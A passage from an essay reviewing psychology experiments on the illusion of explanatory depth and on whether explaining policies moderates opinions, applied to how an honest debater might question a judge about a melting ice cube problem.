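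In the same studies, five trained students read the participants' explanations and rated them on the scale the participants had used for themselves. In the third study, where the average age was 45, participants rated their understanding at 4.22 before explaining and 3.82 afterward, but the raters gave their explanations only 2.92. These participants still overrated their understanding after trying to explain. In the second study, where most participants were university students, self-ratings fell from 3.38 to 3.13, although the raters gave the explanations about 3.5.

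By the raters' standard, the students in the second study hadn't overrated their understanding, and trying to explain led them to underrate it. The raters were undergraduates, so their ratings don't settle how well the students understood devices such as zippers. But a fall in someone's self-rating doesn't prove that her first rating was too high, and a judge who lowers hers may have understood the matter about as well as she first thought.

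### Questions that would reveal a gap

If people mistake what they can see for what they know, a debater should ask the judge about what she can't see. In the ice cube problem, she can see the bubble and the waterline, but not the reason the cube floats at that height. A good diagram might defeat the purpose of the question, because she could read the answer off it. That would be fine if it led her to the right verdict, but she wouldn't learn how little she had known without it.

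Some people overrate their understanding because they confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. They need a more clearly worded question, not a harder one. Suppose the debate is about whether a heat pump can warm a house when it's freezing outside. The judge may rate her understanding highly because she knows how to set the thermostat. The debater can avoid this by asking from the start how the pump's parts move heat from the cold air into the house.

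If the judge has only an outline of the mechanism, a general request to explain it may not reveal this, and the debater would do better to follow up with something like Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic question. To choose that question, the debater has to know where her outline stops, and a debater that understands the true answer is in a good position to guess.

People can mistake what others know for their own understanding, so the debater should ask the judge to explain the mechanism before either side has explained anything, and when she has no search engine or chatbot to hand. It should also ask what she could write down herself, since she may otherwise think she understands the mechanism because she knows physicists have worked it out.

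A judge may lower her rating of her own understanding without writing anything. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people only reflected on their ability to explain something. Reflecting for five seconds reduced their overconfidence as much as reflecting for twenty, so they probably weren't composing explanations in their heads. But a judge who has reflected for five seconds may realise that she can't explain the melting cube and still not know which step in her reasoning is wrong. To find that step, she would probably have to write the explanation out.

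## What a failed explanation does to a person's self-assessment

A judge who gets stuck explaining how the melting ice cube lowers the water level may have noticed a gap in her account of this problem. But she may just feel less knowledgeable in general, in which case she would also lower her rating of how well she understands earthquakes or helicopters. The honest debater needs her to notice the gap, because a gap in the explanation about the bubble is a reason to doubt "it goes down", while a general feeling of ignorance would make her doubt the true answer just as much.

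Most researchers have assumed that people notice specific gaps in their knowledge, an assumption Meyers and colleagues call the specificity principle. If it holds, someone who fails to explain how a zipper works should doubt only her knowledge of zippers. That seems reasonable, since people are generally bad at applying what they learn in one area to another. Chess training, for instance, does little for working memory.

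On the rival account, called the breadth principle, a person who fails to explain one thing concludes that she knows less about many things than she thought. Research on learning gives this some support. In one experiment, people who explained why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule behind it than people who carefully described the items, so explaining seems to push people towards general conclusions. After failing to explain how a zipper works, a person might generalise from "I don't understand this" to "I don't understand much".

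The standard task can't tell these accounts apart, because participants give a second rating only to the things they explained.

### Explaining one thing and re-rating six

In Meyers and colleagues' first experiment, 240 people recruited online rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. They lowered their ratings both for the device they had explained and for the ones they hadn't.

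The participants also judged how similar the devices were. Their ratings of their own understanding didn't fall more for devices similar to the ones they had explained. If explaining a zipper reveals a gap that also matters for sewing machines, for example, ratings should fall more for sewing machines than for helicopters. This was a weak test, because participants judged all the devices to be fairly similar, with averages between 3.3 and 4.1 on a 5-point scale, and because they judged overall resemblance, not whether the devices work in the same way.

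The first experiment had no comparison group. The second, with 327 people, added a group that copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The paragraph was an image, so they had to type it. The third experiment, with 264 people, kept the zipper and the speedometer but replaced the other four devices with snow, earthquakes, the effect of legal immigration on the US job market, and the effect of trade with China on the average American.

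| Experiment | What people re-rated | People | Before | After | Fall | Fall beyond the copying group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device they explained | 240 | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 | no copying group |
| 1 | The other five devices | 240 | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 | no copying group |
| 2 | The device they explained | 156 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 2 | The other five devices | 156 | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
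| 2 | All six, after copying text | 172 | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 | |
| 3 | The thing they explained | 119 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 3 | The other five things | 119 | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 145 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 | |

In Experiment 2, people who explained a device lowered their rating of how well they understood it by 0.36 points on a 7-point scale. People who had only copied text lowered theirs by 0.19, so explaining accounts for 0.17 points of the drop. The people who explained a device also lowered their ratings for devices they hadn't explained by 0.44 points, which is 0.25 more than the drop in the copying group.

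In Experiment 3, the general effect was about the same, at 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27, but the specific effect shrank to 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. We'd see an effect that small if trying to explain made six people in a hundred lower their rating by one point more than copying text would have, and made no difference to the other 94.

These net figures are uncertain. The published test statistics give an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.36 for the explained device in Experiment 2. (The paper reports p = 0.046, but that is from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.) The interval for the explained item in Experiment 3 is about −0.19 to 0.31. So in either experiment, the specific effect could be zero or about a third of a point. The intervals for the general effect exclude zero, at 0.11 to 0.39 in Experiment 2 and 0.11 to 0.43 in Experiment 3.

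Each participant explained only one item and re-rated five others, so it is much harder to measure how explaining an item changes its own rating than how it changes the others. We therefore shouldn't conclude that explaining something else works better than explaining the thing itself. The effect on the explained item also varied a lot between items. In Experiment 3, people who explained how speedometers work rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower. The same happened with snow. Presumably some of them found they could explain more than they had expected.

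### Other reasons for ratings to fall

Asking people to rate themselves a second time lowers their ratings somewhat. In Experiment 3, the copying group's ratings fell about 70 percent as much as ratings for explained items. Meyers and colleagues think some published effects of explaining may come partly from repeated measurement.

Still, rating twice can't account for all of the falls. The copying groups' falls were small (d = 0.13 and 0.08), and comparison groups in earlier studies usually showed no fall at all. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports on an earlier sample of 51 students who explained five devices. For four of the devices, the falls ranged from 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition system. Those students had no comparison group either, but their falls were several times larger than those produced by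 rating twice in Meyers's experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that Meyers and colleagues dropped the rating-scale training that students in this kind of experiment usually get.

Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme the next time. This can't by itself lower a group's average, because although it would explain why people who first gave themselves a 7 later gave themselves a 5, it would also raise the scores of people who started at 1.

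Ratings may also change because participants interpret the scale differently the second time. This alternative explanation is more serious, because Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that clearer wording shrank the illusion. From their second experiment onwards, Meyers and colleagues told participants before both ratings that understanding meant they could give a full mechanistic explanation.

The new wording apparently made people rate themselves more strictly from the start. First ratings for the same six devices averaged 3.99 in Experiment 1 and about 3.5 in Experiment 2, although the two experiments used different groups of people. If ratings fell after explaining only because people had changed how they read the rating question, the new wording should have mostly eliminated the fall. Instead, the fall for the explained device only shrank from 0.39 to 0.36.

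This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can read a definition without learning how hard it is to meet. Someone who has just tried to write "one continuous chain" for a quartz watch knows what a 7 would take, and she can apply that standard to helicopters and sewing machines too. She would then lower all her ratings without thinking she knew any less. A stricter standard predicts the general effect at least as well as a feeling of ignorance does, and self-ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Asking people how many questions about helicopters they expect to answer correctly would help, since a number of correct answers means the same thing before and after trying to explain something.

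Dropout may also have exaggerated the effects. Writing an explanation is harder than copying a paragraph, and fewer people finished the experiments in the explanation groups (156 against 172, then 119 against 145). If those who gave up were the least inclined to examine their knowledge, the ones who stayed would show larger falls in their ratings. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effects were smaller in Experiment 3, where more people dropped out. That is true of the specific effect, but the general effect, measured in points beyond the copying group, was slightly larger. The groups' similar first ratings are more reassuring, because they suggest that people who thought highly of their understanding didn't leave one group much more often than the other.

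Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. They re-rated all six items on a single page right after struggling to explain one, which could have suggested that they should lower every rating. Meyers and colleagues counter with the speedometer and snow results, where ratings of the explained item went up while the others went down. Participants who were only trying to please the experimenters would be unlikely to rate the items that way.

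### Evidence from other laboratories

Roeder and Nelson had already found the general effect in an unpublished 2015 manuscript, which Meyers and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own work. In one of Roeder and Nelson's three experiments, people who explained how a national flat tax might work then reported understanding less about how to introduce merit pay for teachers. Their results were mixed on whether people lower their rating of a topic more after explaining that topic or a different one. Roeder's doctoral dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, concludes that the process behind the illusion doesn't depend on the subject matter.

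One of Roeder and Nelson's results fits badly with the idea that failure causes the general effect. Participants who explained how to boil an egg, which people can usually do, also lowered their ratings for other things, by about as much as those who had explained something harder. Perhaps thinking through any process step by step is enough to make people more careful about the next rating. But the study had no group that explained nothing, so the ratings may have fallen after the egg explanation only because participants gave them twice.

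Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, tested the spread under conditions closer to the original task. They trained students on the scale with examples and asked them to rate their understanding of twelve household devices. The students explained six of the devices, re-rating each one right after explaining it. Then they re-rated the other six one at a time, so they never saw all the ratings together on one page.

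Among the 69 students in the analysis, ratings fell by about 0.5 points for explained devices and 0.9 points for unexplained ones, based on the published averages. Wilson and Marsh suggest that the students overgeneralised, losing confidence about similar devices after producing several explanations they knew were poor.

The order of the ratings could also explain the difference. The students re-rated the first explained device after struggling with one explanation, but re-rated the unexplained devices after struggling with six. If each failure makes students feel slightly more ignorant in general, or judge themselves by a slightly stricter standard, their last ratings would be the lowest whichever devices they were rating. Asking students to re-rate one unexplained device after each explanation would have avoided this. The study also had no group that rated the devices twice without explaining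 any, so the falls of 0.5 and 0.9 include any effect of rating twice.

Even so, three groups of researchers using different procedures have found that ratings also fall for things people didn't explain. This general drop in ratings is probably real, whatever its cause.

### Two effects of one explanation

Explaining one thing may lead people to lower all their ratings, so Wilson and Marsh examined whether the content of the explanation matters. Two assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning statements that one part acts on another. Students who wrote fewer links lowered their rating of that device more, and each additional link was associated with a fall about 0.08 points smaller. Students who thought they had given less of the possible information also lowered their ratings more, but this is less informative because a student who has just rated her understanding as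 a 2 is likely to call her explanation incomplete.

Neither measure clearly predicted how much the students lowered their ratings for unexplained devices. This could be due to the small sample, since the analysis had to use one average per student and perceived completeness still came fairly close to significance (p = 0.075). In Wilson's next experiment, with 133 students, the link count no longer clearly predicted the drop in ratings even for explained devices once she allowed its effect to vary between students.

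In his dissertation, Meyers found a similar contrast. He used ChatGPT to grade people's explanations and compared each grade with the person's initial rating of their own understanding. The further the rating exceeded the grade, the more people lowered their rating for the item they had explained, but this gap was unrelated to how much they lowered their ratings for other items. A woman who rates herself a 6 on zippers and writes an explanation worth a 2 would be expected to lower her zipper rating more than someone who started at 3 and wrote an equally poor explanation. Her rating for snow, which she didn't explain, would also fall, but by an amount unrelated to how badly she did on zippers.

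Part of this contrast may come from how the gap and the fall are calculated. For explained items, both include the person's first rating, so anyone who carelessly ticks too high a number at the start will show a large gap and probably a large fall. For unexplained items, the gap and the fall come from ratings of different things, so a careless rating of one wouldn't link the two in the same way. The count of causal links doesn't have this problem, and it gives a result in the same direction, at least in Wilson and Marsh's experiment.

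Meyers proposes a two-effects model based on these results. When people fail to explain something, they temporarily recognise the gaps in their knowledge of it, and they also feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The specificity and breadth principles would therefore each describe part of what happens.

The model seems to predict that ratings should fall most for the explained item, because both effects apply to it, but the table doesn't show this. The model can still fit if recognising what one knows can raise or lower ratings. People who do worse than they expected lower their ratings, while those who do better raise them, as people did for speedometers. The average change could then be close to zero even though individuals learned something about themselves. The feeling of ignorance about other things only lowers ratings, so it shows up in the average.

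For a debater, the size of the average drop in ratings therefore matters less than whether a judge whose account of the melting cube has many gaps lowers her rating more than one whose account is nearly correct. The evidence on explanation quality suggests that this happens to some extent, but the evidence is modest, coming from one small published experiment and an analysis in a dissertation. Neither measured confidence in an answer, since participants only rated how well they understood things and had no true or false claim to judge.

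### Reflecting without writing

*Reflecting on Explanatory Ability* (Johnson, Murphy and Messer, 2016) compared writing a full explanation with briefly thinking about how well one could explain the mechanism. Across nine experiments, reflection reduced people's overestimation of their understanding almost as much as writing did, and took roughly a twentieth of the time.

Meyers and colleagues suspect that rating twice could account for much of the effect of reflection. This is a fair objection to studies in which the same people rated themselves before and after reflecting. It doesn't apply to studies that compare people who reflected before their only rating with people who didn't reflect, because neither group has an earlier rating to correct. In those studies, it is harder to dismiss the possibility that reflecting changed how people read the scale, since the instruction to reflect tells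 them exactly what kind of understanding the experimenter means.

Reflection also seems to lower people's ratings less evenly than writing does. According to Wilson and Marsh, one of the nine experiments compared simple things, such as Velcro and reading glasses, with complex ones, such as a vacuum cleaner and a computer mouse. People who wrote explanations lowered their ratings by similar amounts for both, while people who only reflected lowered them considerably more for the complex devices. This is probably because people can tell without trying that they can't explain a computer mouse, but notice they have trouble explaining Velcro only when they start to write.

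The ice cube problem looks more like Velcro than like a computer mouse. It has few parts and its false answer takes one sentence, so a judge who only reflects on whether she could explain it may decide that she could.

### A week later

Meyers and colleagues didn't measure how long the effects last, but from experience they expected them to be short-lived. Wilson tested this by bringing 133 students back to the laboratory seven to ten days after they had explained six of twelve devices. She told them to rate their current understanding without trying to remember their earlier ratings, and she excluded devices they had looked up in the meantime.

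In the week after the first session, the students' ratings for the devices they had explained rose slightly but remained well below their starting level. Students who thought their explanations were less complete had larger initial drops and larger recoveries over the week.

The lasting effect doesn't seem to have been knowledge of particular gaps. At the start of the second session, average ratings were 3.13 for devices the students had explained the week before, 3.04 for devices they had only rated, and 2.91 for six devices that were new to the experiment. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the students had remembered getting stuck on the can opener, its rating should have stayed lower than that of a device they had never tried to explain.

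The low ratings for new devices are interesting because Meyers and colleagues had warned that the general effect might not extend to subjects introduced only after the explanation. Rating a device twice can't explain the low ratings, because nobody had rated these devices before. But the new devices included a washing machine, an air conditioner and a humidifier, which may be harder to understand than a zipper or a spray bottle. Wilson also had no group that came back without having explained anything in the first session. Such a group would show how much of the lasting fall in ratings came from practice with the scale.

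When the students explained devices in the second session, their ratings fell again, but only by 0.20 points for devices they were explaining for the second time and by 0.09 for new ones, which could have been chance. Wilson suggests that ratings for the new devices were already too low to fall much further. A judge who decides several debates in a week might similarly begin the later ones with a low opinion of her own understanding. Her rating would then hardly move, so the debater would have to look at what she wrote.

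## Whether explaining a policy moderates opinions about it

A judge who explains the melting ice cube poorly, and then lowers her rating of her own understanding, can still answer "it goes down". The debater benefits only if the judge also becomes less attached to that answer. The best-known experiments on whether people's views change with their rated understanding are about politics, and they are the source of Waytz's hope that the illusion could cool off political disagreements. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues suspected that people often hold strong opinions on complicated policies because they think they know how those policies work (*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, 2013). If so, people who try to explain a policy and fail should take a milder position on it.

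### Milder positions after explaining

In their first experiment, Fernbach and colleagues recruited 198 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants learned a rating scale from examples, much as in Rozenblit and Keil's task, and rated their understanding of six policies. These included sanctions on Iran, a higher retirement age for Social Security (the US public pension), a national flat tax, and a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The participants then explained two of the policies. After each explanation, they rated their understanding of that policy again, gave their position on it from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favor), and said how certain they were of that position. Eighty-seven of them had also given their positions at the beginning.

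Rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Among the 87 people who gave their positions twice, position extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, on a scale where 0 means the midpoint and 3 means either end. The fall would be the same size if 13 in every 100 answers moved one point towards the middle and the rest stayed the same. Extremity fell for all six policies, but only very slightly for Social Security and merit pay for teachers.

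Someone who has just given a bad explanation may feel obliged to tone down the position she gave earlier, even if her opinion hasn't changed. To address this, Fernbach and colleagues looked at the other 111 participants, who gave their positions only after explaining. Their average extremity was 1.19, against 1.41 for the first answers of the 87, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p is about 0.048). The comparison doesn't fully remove the problem, because a person who has managed two vague sentences about a flat tax may feel silly ticking "strongly in favor" even if she hadn't ticked anything before. The 111 had also rated their understanding of six policies before they gave any position, while the 87 gave their positions first, so the ratings alone could have made the 111 more cautious.

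The experiment also can't show how much of the fall in rated understanding came from explaining, because everyone in it explained something. Judging by the copying groups in Meyers's experiments, up to about half of the 0.37 fall might come from answering the same question twice.

Fernbach and colleagues also proposed that trying to explain a policy makes people uncertain about it, and that this uncertainty makes their positions milder. They supported this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables runs through a third. People whose rated understanding fell further tended to be more uncertain of their positions (a correlation of 0.31), and more uncertain people tended to take less extreme positions (−0.75). Together, these two correlations are enough to account for the weaker correlation between the fall in understanding and the extremity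 of the final position (−0.19).

The certainty ratings are the closest measure in the experiment to a judge's confidence in an answer, but they are also its weakest part. Participants rated their certainty only after explaining, so the experiment can't show whether explaining lowered it. They also rated it right after giving their position, and few people say they are strongly against a policy and then say they are unsure. The correlation of −0.75 between the two answers may mean little more than that they measure nearly the same thing. The analysis also used people's final positions, not how far they had moved. People with mild opinions from the start could be more willing to admit that they don't understand the policy, which would produce the same correlations even if nobody changed their mind.

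### Mechanisms against reasons

The prediction that explaining makes people more moderate seems to contradict older research, in which people who justified their position or thought it over tended to become more extreme. Fernbach and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what people think about. If someone asks a supporter of cap-and-trade for her reasons, she can say that polluters ought to pay or that she worries about her grandchildren. She doesn't need to know how the policy works to say this, and since she is looking for points in favor of her view, she will probably find some and feel surer of it. But if someone asks her how a limit on emissions leads step by step to cleaner air, she is much more likely to get stuck, because she has to say who gets the permits, why a company would sell one, and what happens if factories move abroad.

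Explaining a policy could also moderate opinions through another process. Fernbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a chocolate-chip cookie after rating it on either two qualities or six, such as chewiness and butteriness. Those who had considered six qualities gave less extreme verdicts. People who explain a policy may likewise come across drawbacks and side effects they hadn't considered, and moderate their opinion for that reason, without feeling ignorant. Such moderation wouldn't depend on the illusion of explanatory depth.

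In the second experiment, Fernbach and colleagues asked one group to explain mechanisms and another to list reasons for their position. Of the 141 people recruited, 112 passed an attention check, 47 in the mechanism group and 65 in the reasons group. A programming error spoiled the questions on Iran and merit pay, leaving Social Security, health care, the flat tax and cap-and-trade.

The mechanism group again lowered their ratings of their understanding and took milder positions. The reasons group's positions stayed as extreme as before. Their ratings of their understanding fell slightly, though less than the mechanism group's, mainly because of people who couldn't think of any reason. Within the mechanism group, people who lowered their ratings more also moderated their positions more. The correlation was 0.34, though with 47 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to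 0.57.

The claim that explaining mechanisms, unlike giving reasons, moderates opinions depends on the difference between the two groups, since a change in one group and no clear change in the other could easily arise by chance. For extremity, Fernbach and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant at p < 0.05, but their published test statistic (F = 3.90, with 1 and 110 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051. Which side of 0.05 the value falls on matters little, but a result this close to the threshold is fragile. Even if the true effect were exactly as large as they measured, another experiment of the same size would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result.

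Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), in *I know that I know nothing*, point out that more people dropped out when they had to explain mechanisms, both in the 2013 experiments and in their own. As in Meyers's experiments, the people who stayed may have been the ones most willing to reconsider.

### What people did with twenty cents

The third experiment measured behavior. After stating their positions, 92 people either explained how one policy (cap-and-trade or a flat tax) would work or listed reasons for their view of it. Fernbach and colleagues then gave each participant a 20-cent bonus, equal to a fifth of their pay for taking part. Participants could donate the bonus to a group campaigning for or against the policy, keep it, or turn it down.

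Nobody gave money to the side they opposed. Among people who had listed reasons, those with stronger opinions were more likely to donate. This pattern was weaker among people who had explained mechanisms, so for people with extreme opinions, the mechanism group donated less often than the reasons group. The two groups did not clearly differ for people with moderate opinions.

Fernbach and colleagues conclude that explaining mechanisms reduced donations. But the experiment had no group that did neither task, so listing reasons may have increased donations instead. This is a serious possibility because, in older research, thinking about why they held a view made people more extreme. In Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment, people whose reasons were simply evaluations of the policy also became more extreme.

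### Larger experiments

The 2013 experiments had small samples for the effects they tested. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran preregistered replications with many more people in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the donation experiment once, with 343. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining mechanisms, but they didn't take milder positions, and none of the key effects was statistically significant.

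The statistics published in 2013 imply that the two requests differed in their effect on extremity by about 0.38 standard deviations. If the groups were of roughly equal size, the experiment with 306 people would have had about a 91 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, and the one with 405 people about a 97 percent chance. So the original estimate was almost certainly too high. The experiments could more easily have missed an effect half as large, since even a single experiment with all 711 people would have had only about a 70 percent chance of detecting it.

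Crawford and Ruscio also used a small-telescopes analysis to check whether the new estimate of each key effect was so small that the original experiment had little chance of detecting it. If it was, the original result wasn't good evidence for the effect, even if the effect exists. Similarly, an astronomer's sighting of a planet isn't good evidence if a larger telescope shows only a speck too faint for the astronomer's telescope to detect. Only one of the key effects passed this test.

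The participants in the new experiments also started with opinions about as extreme as those of the original participants, so they had as much room to become moderate. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) reports that extremity before explaining was 1.49 and 1.51 in Crawford and Ruscio's two repetitions of the second experiment, compared with 1.48 in 2013. Rated understanding was also about the same.

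*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications with 5,139 citizens of Hong Kong, run after the city's recent political conflict and on more controversial policies than those in the 2013 study. People who explained their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions, the opposite of what Fernbach and colleagues had found. With so many participants, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the result is stronger evidence that explaining didn't noticeably moderate people's positions than that it made them much more extreme.

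The American replications also failed, even though they used an online population much like the original one. This makes it harder to dismiss the Hong Kong study as a test of something else, despite its different issues and the many differences between Hong Kong and the United States.

### Disliking people who disagree

People tend to dislike groups whose political views differ from their own. Voelkel and colleagues thought this dislike might lessen when people found out how little they understood about the policies in dispute, even if their opinions stayed the same. The researchers tested this in two preregistered experiments, with 296 and 492 Americans.

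In the larger experiment, participants first rated how far the views of 30 social groups differed from their own. They then picked the three policies that mattered most to them from a list of ten, and either explained the mechanisms behind these policies or gave reasons for their positions. Finally, they rated how much they liked each group, how willing they were to spend time with its members, and how good or evil they thought it was.

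Rated understanding fell by 0.24 points in the mechanism group and didn't clearly change in the reasons group. This is useful evidence because the participants cared about these policies and had presumably thought about them before. But the link between disagreement and dislike hardly differed between the groups. Voelkel and colleagues measured it as a slope, with both variables on a scale from 0 to 1, so a slope of 0.4 means that dislike is 0.4 higher at the greatest possible disagreement than at none. For people at the political extremes, the slope was 0.41 after giving reasons and 0.40 after explaining mechanisms. For political moderates, it was 0.26 and 0.23.

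Exploratory results from the smaller experiment had suggested that explaining helped among political moderates. The larger experiment was designed to check this, and it found a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Dropout was also high, at 41 percent in the mechanism group and 25 percent in the reasons group. But if the uneven dropout had left the mechanism group with unusually open-minded people, that should have made an effect easier to find.

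### Consequences and protected values

Steven Sloman, one of Fernbach's co-authors in 2013, has since proposed with Vives that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions when they judge it by its consequences, but not when their opinion comes from a protected value, one that they refuse to trade against anything else. Someone who regards assisted suicide as murder may discover that he can't explain how it would affect hospitals, but that gives him no new reason to approve of it. Yılmaz reports that Sloman and Fernbach had already found no moderation on abortion and assisted suicide, while the 2013 policies were mostly about taxes, pensions and health care.

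This is a sensible distinction, much like the one between knowing that aspirin works and knowing how it works. The policies that *Too humble for words* lists from this research, such as cancelling student debt and capping the price of prescription medicines, are ones whose consequences should matter to at least some people.

But the distinction doesn't explain the American failures very well. Crawford and Ruscio tried to repeat the original experiments closely, so they used the kind of issue on which moderation had supposedly occurred. The distinction could explain their results only if, within a few years, these issues had changed from questions about consequences into questions of protected values. That could happen to health care as a country's politics grow more bitter. But we might then expect people to start with more extreme positions than in 2013, and they didn't.

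The Hong Kong study is easier to reconcile with the reply, because its issues were more controversial and people may well have attached protected values to them. But the reply implies only that explaining makes no difference on such issues, so it doesn't account for people becoming more extreme.

Yılmaz tested the distinction directly in a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University. 69 students rated how much their opinions on 23 Turkish policies were based on their moral beliefs. She used these ratings to select four moral issues (a ban on abortion, a ban on hunting, paternity leave, and support for Syrian refugees) and four non-moral ones, such as daylight saving time and the age at which children start school. She then ran two experiments with 241 and 250 students, who either explained the effects of two moral and two non-moral policies or gave reasons for their positions. For the second experiment,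 she replaced two of the non-moral issues because students had felt they understood them much less well than the moral ones.

| Experiment | Issues | Fall in rated understanding, mechanisms | Fall in rated understanding, reasons | Fall in extremity, mechanisms | Fall in extremity, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-moral | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 1 | Moral | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
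| 2 | Non-moral | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Moral | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

If Sloman is right, extremity should fall mainly when people explain non-moral issues. In the first experiment, extremity on these issues fell by 0.10, close to the 0.13 found in 2013, but the difference from the group that gave reasons could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, it fell by only 0.02, less than in the group that gave reasons. Averaged over the four rows, the students who explained mechanisms lowered their rated understanding by 0.44 points and their extremity by less than 0.03.

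There are good reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Yılmaz designed her experiments to detect an effect of at least 0.4 standard deviations, which is slightly more than the difference between the two requests in 2013, so they could have missed a smaller one. Students also started with less extreme opinions on the non-moral issues, where Sloman expects moderation, so those opinions had less room to moderate. And she didn't ask the students in the main experiments how moral each issue was to them personally, though some people have strong principles about issues like the retirement age.

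Many students also didn't do what Yılmaz asked. In the first experiment, 40 of the 102 in the mechanism group gave no mechanistic explanation for any of the four policies, and in the second, 50 of 130 gave none. Most of the others gave one or two, usually with a single cause and a single effect. An experiment can't show much about the effects of explaining if so many people don't explain anything. Yılmaz repeated her analyses without these students and still found no support for the predictions about non-moral issues. But excluding them makes the groups harder to compare, because the students left in the mechanism group were all able or willing to explain a policy, and the reasons group wasn't screened in a comparable way.

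Sloman's evidence was also mixed, at least at first. When Yılmaz wrote to him, Sloman described three studies. In the first, rated understanding and extremity fell for issues of consequence but not for issues of value, as he expected. In the second, rated understanding fell only for issues of value. In the third, people became more extreme on issues of consequence. The position he published with Vives fits the first study much better than the other two.

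Even if the distinction is right, explanation may moderate opinions on only a few political issues. According to Skeptic's *The True Cost of Conviction*, Sloman argues in a later book that people rely on sacred values more often than they should, especially on social and political issues. Voelkel's data support this to some extent. Participants chose the policies most important to them and rated how closely their feelings about these policies were connected to their core moral beliefs. The ratings averaged 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

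People don't have protected values about how melting ice affects the water level in a glass, so asking for mechanisms could help a debate judge with such a question even if explaining is useless in politics. But the debate proposal would need its own evidence, because Yılmaz's results give little reason to think that choosing a non-moral issue is enough to make explaining work.

### Do the two changes go together?

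Perhaps explaining a policy has no average effect on opinions because only the few people who discover that they don't understand it become more moderate. If so, the people whose rated understanding falls most should be the ones whose positions change.

Some evidence suggests that explaining a policy can moderate opinions about it. In *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times*, people tried to explain matters such as the symptoms of Covid-19 and the risk of infection. The more they lowered their ratings of how well they understood these two topics, the less extreme they tended to become in their support for self-restraint during the pandemic. Among opponents of self-restraint, those whose rated understanding of its effects fell further also moved further towards the middle.

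Yılmaz's correlations are less consistent. Among students who explained mechanisms in her first experiment, the fall in rated understanding of non-moral issues correlated at 0.33 with the fall in extremity, almost exactly what Fernbach and colleagues found. In her second experiment the correlation was −0.04. On moral issues it was 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, though the two changes shouldn't be connected if protected values block the effect. Among students in the second experiment who only gave reasons, the correlation on moral issues was 0.28, so the two ratings can move together even when no one has explained a mechanism.

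Lower ratings of understanding and more moderate opinions could also be correlated because some people answer all questions more cautiously after a tiring task. They choose a lower number for understanding and a number nearer the middle for their opinion, but neither change causes the other. Testing whether lower rated understanding changes opinions requires lowering it in some people and not in others. The replications did this, and rated understanding fell but opinions did not change.

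### Policy opinions and factual beliefs

The first step has held up fairly well. People usually rate their understanding of a policy lower after explaining it, as they do with zippers and can openers. Fernbach, Crawford and Ruscio, Voelkel and Yılmaz all found this, although the falls are only a fraction of a point. It is less certain that explaining mechanisms lowers ratings more than giving reasons does. In Yılmaz's experiments the difference was in the expected direction all four times but passed her strict threshold only once, and she cites a similar experiment by Kirk that found no clear fall. This may be partly because the two requests overlap. Some of her students gave causal explanations when she had asked for reasons, and a judge who is asked why she thinks the water level goes down could easily do the same.

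The second link, from lower rated understanding to a milder opinion, is in serious doubt. The evidence for it comes mainly from three experiments with about 400 people in total, and larger experiments have not reproduced their result. Explaining a policy probably has little or no effect, on average, on how strongly people support or oppose it.

How much this matters for a debate depends on how closely a policy opinion resembles a factual belief, such as one about ice. A policy opinion combines beliefs about what the policy would do with feelings about what is fair or important. Suppose a man supports a flat tax because he thinks it would be cheaper to collect and because he thinks everyone should pay the same rate. He tries to explain how it would save money, fails, and becomes much less sure that it would. He may still tick 6 on the scale because he still thinks equal rates are fair. An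 experimenter who recorded only his position would conclude that explaining had no effect, even though the man had lost confidence in the kind of claim that a debate judge has to assess. The failed replications therefore don't show that people keep their factual beliefs after a failed explanation.

If these experiments had succeeded, they wouldn't have shown the opposite either. He might have moved from 6 to 5 only because he felt that someone who can't explain a policy shouldn't support it strongly.

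The judge in the ice cube debate has no preference about where the water ends up, so she can't appeal to fairness when her account of the bubble fails. That gives some reason to expect her to give up her answer more easily than people give up political opinions. Even if she does become less sure, the debater needs a different measure from the one used in the policy experiments. Under position extremity, a supporter who moves from 7 to 5 has moderated as much as an opponent who moves from 1 to 3, and a person who switches from 6 to 2 hasn't changed at all. An honest debater needs the judge to move away from the false answer. If she had started out believing that the water level stays the same, the same loss of confidence would move her away from the truth.

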